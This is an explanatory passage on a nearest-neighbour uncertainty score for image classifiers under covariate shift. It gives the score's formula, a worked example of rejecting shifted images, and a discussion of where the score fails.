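In *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) derived an uncertainty score for covariate shift. They compare a new image with the training images whose features are closest to its own. They treat the prediction as uncertain if these neighbours belong to different classes or if the network saw few training images with similar features.

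For two classes, let $\eta$ be the estimated probability of the first class, based on the neighbours' labels, and let $p(x)$ be the density of training images around the new one. With $N$ training images and a constant $C$, the uncertainty is

$$U(x)=\min(\eta,\,1-\eta)+2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\tau(x),\qquad \tau(x)^2=\frac{C}{N}\cdot\frac{\eta(1-\eta)}{p(x)}$$

The first term is the chance of error that remains even with unlimited training data. The second estimates the added risk of having too few similar examples, and it grows as the density falls. For an image with $\eta$ equal to 0.9 and $C/(N\,p(x))$ equal to 0.01, $\tau$ is 0.03 and the uncertainty is 0.15. If a shifted image has the same $\eta$ but a density 25 times lower, $\tau$ rises to 0.15 and the uncertainty to 0.34. A rule that rejects images with uncertainty above 0.25 would accept the first image and reject the second, although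 their estimated class probabilities are the same.

Kotelevskii and colleagues prove that a rejection rule based on their estimates approaches the best possible one as the training data grow. They report strong results on several datasets, including versions of ImageNet. They chose the score's main setting by cross-validation on the training images, so they didn't tune it on a particular shift.

Any weakness in the network's features affects the score. If a rotated 6 has the features of a 9, many training images surround it and the density is high. Even a low density doesn't guarantee a high uncertainty. If all the neighbours that the program uses belong to one class, $\eta$ is 0 or 1 and both terms of the formula are zero, however far away those neighbours are. Anyone using the score on rotated or covered photographs should check how often this happens, particularly on those the classifier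 gets wrong.
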